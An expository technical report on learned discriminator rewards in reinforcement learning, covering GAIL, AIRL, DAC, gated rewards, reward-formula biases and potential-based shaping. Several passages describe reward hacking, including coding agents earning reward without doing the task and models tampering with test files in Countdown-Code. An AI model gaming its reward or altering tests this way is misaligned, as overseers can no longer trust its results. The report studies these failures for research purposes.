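# Learned discriminator rewards in reinforcement learning and how they drift from the true objective

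## What a discriminator reward is and how it can differ from the task

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot's control program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Sometimes the designer can compute it with a formula or a checking program. When good behaviour is easier to show than to define, the designer can instead collect examples of it and train a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish them from the agent's own behaviour. The agent then gets more reward for behaviour that the discriminator scores as more like the examples.

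A discriminator reward therefore measures resemblance, but the designer usually wants more than that. A robot can move much like the people in the recordings and still fail to do its task.

### Policy, reward, return and discount

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might have the robot recharge nine times in ten when the charge is low, and search otherwise.

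The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount γ between 0 and 1, the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. If γ is 0.9 and the robot finds a can on its first and third steps, its return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. If the battery runs flat on the fourth step, the penalty adds 0.729 × −3, and the return drops to about −0.38. An episode is one self-contained run, such as a single play of a game. Learning algorithms adjust the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over all the ways an episode could turn out by chance.

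### True objective, task reward and proxy reward

The true objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. For the robot, it might be a tidy office where staff can work in peace. The task reward is what the environment or a checking program gives for doing the task, here +1 per can. An agent can earn the task reward without achieving the true objective. For example, a robot that tipped its bin out on the floor and picked up the same cans again would earn another +1 for each can. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess agent that is rewarded for capturing pieces and might find a way to capture them but lose the game.

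A proxy reward is any reward that an agent optimises in place of the true objective, such as the can count or a discriminator's score. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) similarly describes behaviour that diverges from the intended objective when a model optimises a proxy, and *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes an agent that "obtains reward without accomplishing the intended task". One task in that benchmark is to compute the layout of web pages, where the value "display: block" is right for most elements. A program that always printed this value could do well under a lenient check, so the check gives credit for an element only when all of its layout values are correct.

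*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter definition. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J(π) is the expected return of a policy π. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, by 1 to 0, while the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one.

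That definition concerns what could happen under a pair of rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by how an actual policy performs. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. By that standard, an agent that exploits a loophole but still outperforms the baseline is not hacking, although Skalse and colleagues would call the reward pair hackable if the exploit scores higher on the proxy than a policy with more true reward.

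### The adversarial training loop

The idea of learning from a discriminator comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other, so that improvement in one pushed the other to improve. A generator turned random noise into samples, and a discriminator estimated the probability that a sample came from the real data. The generator learned from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how a small change in the sample would change the discriminator's estimate.

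A robot has no such gradient to follow all the way back, because its actions are partly random and the physical world lies between them and the score. Reinforcement learning needs only a number. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the discriminator to supply that number, and their method goes by the initials GAIL. The learner in their setting has recordings of an expert, cannot ask the expert for more, and receives no task reward. One older approach, behavioural cloning, copies the expert's action in each recorded state, and small errors compound as the learner strays into states that the expert never visited. Another, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be the best possible, and often has to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem at every step of the search. GAIL alternates small updates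 instead:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the training program records the states it passes through and the actions it takes.
2. The program takes a batch of these state–action pairs and a batch from the examples, and adjusts the discriminator to tell them apart. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample is an example. Training raises the average of log D over the examples plus the average of log(1 − D) over the agent's behaviour, which pushes D towards 1 on the examples and towards 0 on the agent.
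3. A formula turns D into a reward. The one that matches GAIL is −log(1 − D), under which a step with D = 0.1 earns 0.11, one with D = 0.5 earns 0.69 and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.30. Other designers use log D, or D itself.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm treats these numbers like any other reward and shifts the policy towards actions with a higher expected return.
5. The agent goes back to the first step with its new policy.

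In Ho and Ermon's formulas, D is the probability that a sample comes from the agent, which is the reverse of the convention used here. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) follow the same convention as this report in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and point out the mismatch.

A co-trained discriminator keeps learning alongside the agent, so the reward for the same action changes during training. Ideally, the agent's behaviour comes to match the examples so closely that the discriminator can only guess, and D is 1/2 everywhere. A frozen discriminator is trained beforehand and then stays fixed, which makes the reward steadier but leaves any mistakes uncorrected.

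### Discriminators and preference reward models

Another common kind of learned reward comes from human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward function to the answers. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the function gives to the two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

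exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A one-point lead thus means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same construction for language models, with a chosen and a rejected answer in place of the clips.

A discriminator's labels record only where a sample came from, whereas a preference model's comparisons record which sample a person judged to be better. If a person in the recordings drops a can, the drop is labelled as an example. If the robot finds a quicker route than anyone in the recordings took, the route is labelled as agent behaviour, and the discriminator learns to give it a low score. Because comparisons record judgements, people can use them to teach things they recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as how a machine with a very unhuman body should move.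 Comparisons also take human time, while a discriminator's labels need no further human work once the examples exist. With more data, a preference model gets closer to what its raters think is good, but a discriminator gets better at identifying where samples came from.

The two are otherwise alike. Each is a network fitted to a limited sample, and the agent soon produces behaviour outside that sample. An agent that maximises the network's output gains as much from its errors as from its correct outputs. Both are learned proxies, which Skalse and colleagues warn can be dangerous to optimise.

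### Alone, added or gating

GAIL uses the discriminator's score as the whole reward. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, add it to a task reward instead. They train simulated characters to do things like reach a target or dribble a ball in the style of a set of motion clips, and the reward at each step is

r = w_G · r_G + w_S · r_S,

where r_G is the task reward, r_S the discriminator reward for style, and the two w's are mixing weights, both 0.5 in their main tasks. In their terms the task reward covers what the character should do and the style reward how it should do it. Sutton and Barto advise designers to keep the "how" out of the reward altogether. Peng and colleagues put it there on purpose, because natural movement is part of what an animator wants and nobody has a good formula for it.

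Multiplying is the remaining option. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train language models on tasks that have both an automatic check and a stock of demonstrations. When the task is to fix a bug, the check is a set of unit tests and the examples are patches that people wrote. The reward is D if the patch passes the tests and zero if it fails. This is a gated reward. Damani and colleagues compare it with D alone and with a plain sum, and the three treat the same four patches quite differently:

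| Patch | D alone | Check + D | Check × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, D = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Passes, D = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Fails, D = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fails, D = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With D alone, a broken patch that looks human-written gets the same reward as a working one that does. With the sum, the mixing weight determines which patch gets the higher reward. At equal weights, the odd-looking patch that works scores higher than the human-looking patch that doesn't, 1.1 to 0.9, but doubling the weight on D reverses the order, 1.2 to 1.8. The product needs no mixing weight, and the discriminator needs training only on patches that pass, because its score doesn't affect the reward for patches that fail.

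With gating, a patch that passes the tests but is unlike the examples earns barely more than a failure. This is a fault if the tests are sound, because the agent loses reward for an unusual but correct solution. It helps if the tests have a loophole that people seldom use, because a patch that exploits the loophole will tend to look unlike the examples, and a low D removes most of the reward it would have earned. A discriminator can therefore curb hacking of a flawed task reward, although it can also be hacked itself.

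### Where drift comes in, and what kind of evidence bears on it

An agent trained on a discriminator's score can drift from the true objective because of the reward formula, the features the discriminator uses, optimisation against an imperfect scorer, or the mixing of rewards.

Even when D is accurate, the choice of reward formula can affect how long the agent tries to make an episode last. Whatever the behaviour looks like, the reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while log D is always negative, which encourages the agent to end it.

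A discriminator will use any feature that separates the two sets of samples. If people recorded the can-collecting examples in the morning and the robot practises at night, the discriminator can tell them apart by the light from the windows, a spurious feature that has nothing to do with success. For text, Damani and colleagues mention verbosity, word choice and formatting as spurious features. Designers respond by limiting the discriminator's inputs. Peng and colleagues give it joint rotations, velocities and the positions of hands and feet, but no information about the task. For story writing, Damani and colleagues give it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead of the full text.

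Even with well-chosen features, D is an estimate, and it is least reliable for behaviour unlike anything in the discriminator's training data. Training a policy to score highly can produce such behaviour. Over-optimisation means continuing that training past the point where the true objective begins to fall.

Combining a discriminator reward with the task reward can cause problems even when the discriminator makes no errors. If most human patches are small, a bonus for resembling them favours small edits, even in a program that needs a large one. If the bonus has enough weight, the policy with the highest total reward is no longer the one that fixes the most bugs.

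Theory, controlled experiments and reported cases provide different kinds of evidence. A proof establishes what can or must happen under stated assumptions, which may be unrealistic. For example, one result in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, which they call computationally prohibitive in practice. An experiment can show whether an effect appears in one particular setting and how large it is there, but it needs a stand-in for the true objective that the agent does not train on. Damani and colleagues use Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic problems from Khalifa and colleagues in which the model can tamper with the test file. They use the file the model returns for training and the original for evaluation. Reported cases come mostly from people who were building something else and noticed odd behaviour, and they seldom isolate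 the cause. They are good evidence that a failure can occur outside an experiment set up to look for it, but poor evidence of how often it does, because people whose systems behaved as intended had nothing to report.

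## Theory: what the score measures and how the reward formula biases behaviour

### The optimal discriminator

Suppose the discriminator has unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, so that training makes it as accurate as a classifier can be. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out what such a discriminator computes for images, and Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give the derivation for behaviour. It starts from the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes action a in state s and discounts later visits:

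ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Let p_example be this frequency in the examples and p_agent the frequency in the agent's behaviour. For each state–action pair, training looks for the D that maximises

p_example · log D + p_agent · log(1 − D).

The slope of this expression is p_example / D − p_agent / (1 − D). It reaches zero at

D* = p_example / (p_example + p_agent).

If picking up a can makes up 6% of the examples and 2% of the robot's behaviour, D* for that step is 0.75. Dividing D* by 1 − D* gives the density ratio x = p_example / p_agent, which is 3 here. All the usual rewards are functions of x. The reward −log(1 − D*) equals log(1 + x), log D* equals −log(1 + 1/x), and log D* − log(1 − D*) equals log x.

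The density ratio has no term for task success. Suppose people drop a can in 2% of their steps and the robot does so in 1%. D* for a drop is then 2/3, so the robot earns more for dropping a can than for anything it does as often as people do. If the robot puts a can in the bin in 10% of its steps and people do so in only 8%, D* for that step is 0.44, and it falls further as the robot gets better at the job.

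Once the agent matches the examples and D settles at 1/2, every step earns the same reward, whichever action the agent takes. For this reason Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward function. The discriminator can guide an agent towards the examples during training, but a new agent could not learn the task from the final discriminator.

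In practice, discriminators can stop being informative sooner. In *RILe*, Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) used GAIL to train a simulated humanoid robot to walk, and correlated changes in the reward function with changes in the robot's performance. The correlation was positive at first, but soon turned negative and stayed that way. They suspect that the discriminator's output had come to change too little to reflect small improvements. The result comes from one robot, and GAIL was a competitor to their own method.

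The formula also determines which mismatches are penalised most. If the discriminator is optimal and all episodes have the same length, training with −log(1 − D) minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is symmetric and never exceeds log 2. Training with log D − log(1 − D) minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_agent / p_example) over the agent's behaviour. This divergence is 0.69 for an agent that learns only one of two equally common routes in the examples, but infinite for an agent that spends 1% of its time on something the examples never contain.

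### Three formulas and their pull on episode length

When every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward raises all returns equally and leaves the best policy unchanged, even if it changes the sign of the rewards. If the agent can influence episode length, a constant c per step adds c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ) to the return of an episode with T steps. With a discount of 0.99 and c = 0.69, ten steps add 6.6 and an endless episode adds 69.

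| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Range | Pull on episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0 to ∞ | Longer |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −∞ to 0 | Shorter |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | −∞ to ∞ | Shorter while D is below 1/2, longer while it is above |

Survival bias, the pull towards longer episodes, can help an agent that must stay upright, and termination bias, the pull towards shorter ones, can help an agent that must reach a goal quickly. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the formula that can give positive or negative rewards is also biased early in training. An untrained agent's behaviour is easy to distinguish from the examples, so most of its rewards are negative, and the agent often learns to end the episode before it learns to imitate.

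### A loop that earns more than the example

Kostrikov and colleagues show survival bias in an environment with three states: s1, s2 and a goal. From s1 the agent can only move to s2. From s2 it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to s1. The expert demonstration goes from s1 to s2 to the goal. An agent that goes back to s1 once before finishing takes four steps instead of two.

Counting all steps equally, the move from s1 to s2 makes up half of the example's steps and half of the agent's, so D* is 1/2. The move from s2 to the goal makes up half of the example's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so D* is 2/3. The move back to s1 never occurs in the example, so D* is 0. In natural logarithms, −log(1 − D) gives these moves 0.693, 1.099 and 0. With a discount of 0.99, the returns are:

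- example: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78
- loop: 0.693 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 ≈ 2.44

The discriminator makes no mistake here, and the agent earns nothing for the wrong move. The detour still has the higher return because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. The example's route would have the higher return only with a discount factor below about 0.73. Kostrikov and colleagues print the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms, but the ranking is the same. Their first equation uses the opposite labels for D, as Ho and Ermon's formulas do.

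The incentive to loop back remains even if the agent copies the example exactly. D is then 1/2 for both of its moves, and the route earns 1.38. Looping back once would earn 2.05, even if the move back still earned nothing.

Retraining the discriminator may not break the loop either. An agent that moves back and forth between s1 and s2 forever earns 0.693 on every second step, or 34.8 in total. The agent never moves to the goal, so retraining pushes D for that move towards 1, and an exactly optimal discriminator would make its reward infinite. In practice, because the move ends the episode, its reward must exceed about 34.5 to beat continuing the loop, which requires D to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1.

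The bias comes from the reward after termination. Most programs stop adding rewards when an episode ends, which is equivalent to putting the agent in a state where it earns 0 forever. That state is the worst one possible if all other rewards are positive, and the best if they are all negative. The discriminator has no effect on this 0 because it never scores what comes after the episode ends.

Kostrikov and colleagues measured the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. They replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so every step earned 0.69 whatever the robot did. The agent used no examples, yet it scored around 1,000. This was about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning scored. Much of the apparent success at imitation on such a task could therefore come from the sign of the reward.

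### A reward for what follows the end

In Discriminator-Actor-Critic, or DAC, the discriminator also scores the state after termination. The training program adds a step in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, to every finished episode of the examples and of the agent. One extra input marks this state with a 1, and all the other inputs are 0. The value of the final step becomes

r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r_absorbing / (1 − γ)

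instead of r(s_T, a_T) alone. Kostrikov and colleagues tried calculating the second term directly, but training was much more stable when the learning algorithm estimated it step by step.

In the three-state environment this reverses the preference. Under perfect imitation D is 1/2 in the absorbing state too, so the agent keeps earning 0.693 per step after it reaches the goal. The example's route then earns 69.3 and the route with one loop earns 68.6. The agent gains nothing by lasting longer, and it loses one step's reward by moving back to s1.

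Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded the examples with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. An agent trained with the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state failed completely despite having 600 examples, while DAC learned the tasks quickly. The comparison may combine two changes, because the published DAC algorithm adds the absorbing state and also uses log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

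### Tasks with several ways to end

DAC uses the same absorbing state however an episode ends. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, object that many tasks can end in failure as well as success. For example, a robot that should pick up a glass might break it. In DAC both endings lead to the same stream of later rewards, which can make up most of the return. With the numbers above, an agent that follows the example until its last step and then ends the episode the wrong way still gets 68.6 of a possible 69.3 from that step on, so a small error in the learned reward could hide the difference.

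Jena and colleagues extend the argument about loops to expert episodes of any length. They assume an oracle discriminator that gives a reward R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other. An agent can follow the expert until one step before the end, then alternate wrong and right actions forever. If the expert's episode has p steps, the agent gives up γ^(p−1) · R and gains γ^p · R / (1 − γ²). This increases its return whenever γ exceeds 0.618, and designers usually set γ close to 1.

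They instead use log D − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. With this reward, the oracle gives +R for expert actions and −R for others. Alternating near the end adds −γ^(p−1) · R / (1 + γ), whereas finishing properly adds γ^(p−1) · R, so finishing is better at any discount. Ending the episode the wrong way is also worse, because it replaces the last +R with −R. However, the proof compares complete strategies, and an untrained agent cannot yet follow the expert. If nearly all its actions earn −R, it loses least by ending the episode at once.

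Jena and colleagues compared the rewards in five small grid worlds. Empty and DoorKey end only when the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way. DistShift has lava, which also ends the episode. The table gives success rates over three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

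| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log 0.5 at every step, no examples | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With −log(1 − D), the agents wandered until the time limit. With a constant penalty, the agent solved Empty without any examples, and in GoToDoor it went to the nearest door, which was sometimes red. The neutral reward did best or tied for best everywhere, but its lead over log D in GoToDoor was only about two episodes in 60. The DAC row comes from Jena and colleagues' version, which learns only from the current policy's data, whereas the original also reuses older data. The low scores of their version are weaker evidence against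 the absorbing state than the argument about shared endings.

### Recovering a reward that transfers

Fu and colleagues had used log D − log(1 − D) earlier for a different purpose. They wanted to work out the reward that the expert was pursuing, so that a new agent could optimise it in a changed environment. If this worked in general, a designer could get an estimate of the true objective from examples, and not just a measure of resemblance. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, puts the agent's own action probabilities π(a|s) into the discriminator:

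D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

Training adjusts only the function f, and log D − log(1 − D) equals f − log π(a|s). When imitation succeeds, D is 1/2 as before, but exp(f) must then equal π(a|s), so f still reflects how often the expert takes each action. If the expert searches for cans nine times in ten and waits otherwise, f is −0.11 for searching and −2.30 for waiting.

This version of f still rewards copying. It favours the actions that suited the training environment, and if someone moves a wall, it may favour walking into it. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

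f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The h terms cannot change which policy is best in one fixed environment, a result that the next section takes up, but they can mislead an agent when the environment changes. The aim is for h to absorb them and leave the real reward in g.

Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, under strong conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the environment must be deterministic, and the expert must be optimal in a sense that allows some randomness. Chains of links must also connect every state to every other, where two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step. DAC's three-state environment fails this last condition, because s1 leads only to s2 and no other state leads to s2. Real demonstrations will often fail the condition on the expert. If people drop cans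 by accident, a method that assumes they act optimally has to treat the drops as part of what they wanted.

In random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only reward g recovered the true reward. When Fu and colleagues changed how actions led from state to state, an agent trained on g performed as well as one trained on the true reward, while an agent trained on a learned reward that also depended on the action did only slightly better than a random policy. When they moved a wall in a maze, only the agent trained on the state-only reward reached the goal consistently. They also learned a reward on a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new agent trained on that reward turned round and crawled forward, scoring 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL had learned on the undamaged robot scored −59.

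Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with one that could not. Orsini and colleagues later found that including π(a|s) in the discriminator hurt imitation, mainly because it worked badly with an algorithm that learns from old data, while the h terms made little difference. They did not test transfer. Albaba and colleagues tested a mild form of it by freezing an AIRL reward and training new humanoid agents on it with noise added to their actions. Scores fell only from 5,623 to 4,967 at the highest noise level.

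In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recovering the true reward still requires that it depend only on the state. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how well such rewards work with different policy-learning algorithms. Many objectives don't meet this state-only condition. An objective that includes energy use, for example, depends on actions as well as states.

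### From small models to large comparisons

The three-state loop shows that even an exact discriminator can favour the wrong route, so collecting more examples or using a larger network cannot fully fix the problem. Changing only the reward after termination reverses the preference, which isolates the cause. The example does not show how often trained agents find such loops, or how much the bias matters relative to other factors in a large environment. Its oracle rewards are also fixed, whereas a co-trained discriminator changes the rewards throughout training.

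In a larger study, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks, drew dozens of settings at random and compared reward formulas by how well their best configurations did. In five of the tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops a pen, so longer episodes go with better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these tasks. Adding one removed the advantage, which suggests that the advantage came largely from survival bias.

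Once the absorbing state was in place, the best reward formula depended on who had produced the examples. With examples from trained agents, log D − log(1 − D) did best in every task, and log D was only marginally behind. With human examples, −log(1 − D) did best. The people could stop when they thought they had finished, but the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the agent may have been unable to match the human examples exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a divergence with an upper limit works better in this situation. They had human examples for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

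*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight formulas on six simulated tasks without an absorbing state. The table shows normalised returns for five of them, where values near 1 indicate successful imitation.

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
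| D | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| exp(D) | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The reward formula hardly mattered in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes always run for the same number of steps. In the other four tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or gets into a bad position, and log D failed in all of them. Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagine, and termination bias more widespread. The choice of tasks explains much of this pattern, since a bias towards long episodes helps a robot that has to stay upright. However, a reward that is always positive can still work poorly. The reward exp(D) is never below 1, and it did badly on Ant and Walker2d, perhaps because even very poor behaviour earned a large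 reward.

The neutral reward that did best in Jena and colleagues' grid worlds failed on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Termination bias early in training would explain both results. In a grid world, an agent that tries to end the episode quickly will often head for the goal, but in Hopper it can end the episode by falling over. The learning algorithm also mattered on BipedalWalker, where the neutral reward did poorly with PPO, which learns from recent behaviour, and very well with TD3, which also learns from stored experience.

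Albaba and colleagues compared GAIL and AIRL on seven harder tasks, in which simulated robots imitate recorded human movement. GAIL scored higher on all seven, with scores from 181 to 950 compared with 80 to 568 for AIRL, on a scale where an expert scores 1,000. The two methods use different discriminators as well as different reward formulas, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the reward's sign.

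According to the documentation for imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, tasks with variable episode lengths are a poor test of reward learning. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, it drives up a hill, and the episode ends at the top. An agent can solve either task knowing only whether the reward is positive or negative. Adding an absorbing state doesn't remove this information, but lets every algorithm exploit it equally. The documentation recommends fixed-length episodes, and by default the library stops with an error if someone trains GAIL or AIRL on anything else.

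### A formula found by search

Chirra and colleagues searched for a better formula by trial and error. They wrote formulas as short programs, starting with four human-designed ones, and had the language model GPT-4.1-mini combine pairs of them into new ones. For each of 200 candidates, they trained agents on a simplified version of the game *Space Invaders* and measured how far the agents' behaviour was from the expert's. They chose the pairs for each new round from the formulas whose agents came closest to the expert. The search took three hours.

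The winning formula, which they call DAIL, is 0.5 · D · (tanh(log x) + 1), where x is the density ratio. In terms of D alone, this is

D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²).

DAIL's reward is 0.001 at D = 0.1, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.89 at D = 0.9. It differs from −log(1 − D) mainly in how it treats poor behaviour. Chirra and colleagues associate a log ratio of about −2 with random policies. At that ratio, −log(1 − D) still gives 0.13, or 18% of its value for behaviour that matches the examples exactly, while DAIL gives 0.002, less than 1% of its value for an exact match. They think rewarding poor behaviour so little makes the reward less noisy.

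On *Space Invaders*, DAIL brought the agent's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than −log(1 − D) did and raised the return by 12.5%. It also had the best overall results on two other games and the best results on most measures for five simulated robots, although log D − log(1 − D) had a slightly higher median there. DAIL's advantage over −log(1 − D) depended on how the discriminator was regularised. DAIL did better in three of the five setups tested, one of which used no regularisation, and worse in the other two. A second search found formulas of much the same shape.

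Chirra and colleagues note that DAIL does not correspond to any valid divergence of the usual family, so it has no theoretical guarantee. Their search also selected for closeness to the expert, which still measures resemblance, although the returns improved too. DAIL is always positive, so it also has a survival bias. In the three-state environment, with D still 1/2 and 2/3, it gives the loop a higher return (1.01) than the example's route (0.78). Chirra and colleagues fixed every robot episode at 1,000 steps, which makes this bias harmless, but they let the games vary in length.

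## Theory: when an added reward changes which behaviour is best

An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task can take a very long time to find that reward by trial and error. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Adding a discriminator reward to a task reward has the same structure, even when the purpose is to influence the agent's style rather than speed up learning. In either case, the policy with the highest total return may not be the one that does the task best.

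### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

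Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move, forward or back, gives −1. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each forward move. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting, an agent that does this for long enough collects more reward than one that goes to the goal. Subtracting 3 for each backward move fixes this, because stepping forward and back then gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer changed the reward.

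### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. The policies that are optimal for the combined reward are then exactly the ones that are optimal for the task reward alone.

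The proof adds up what the agent collects from F over an episode:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the episode goes on. The sum therefore approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Single moves around a loop can still earn a positive F, but no policy can raise its total F by looping.

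Episodes that end need an extra condition, because γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes. Suppose a robot's episode can end either at its charging dock or at the bottom of a staircase, which the designer has given a potential of 5. With γ = 0.99, falling down the stairs and ending the episode at time step 10 would add 0.99¹⁰ × 5, or about 4.5, to the return. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every end state to zero.

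The h terms in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, γh(s′) − h(s), have the same form as F, so they cannot change the best policy in the environment where the agent trains.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary in a limited sense, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains. If the designer assumes nothing about the task reward or about how actions lead from state to state, no other kind of added reward is safe in every case, apart from changes such as rescaling the task reward. Many other additions may still be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

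### Why a discriminator reward lacks this form

A potential-based reward F gives the same total, γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start), for every n-step route between two states. Suppose a robot can cross an office in ten steps by either walking upright or crawling, and is standing at the end in both cases. F gives both crossings the same total, but a discriminator trained on recordings of people walking should give the upright one much more. If a style reward were potential-based, it would give the agent no lasting reason to prefer one style to another.

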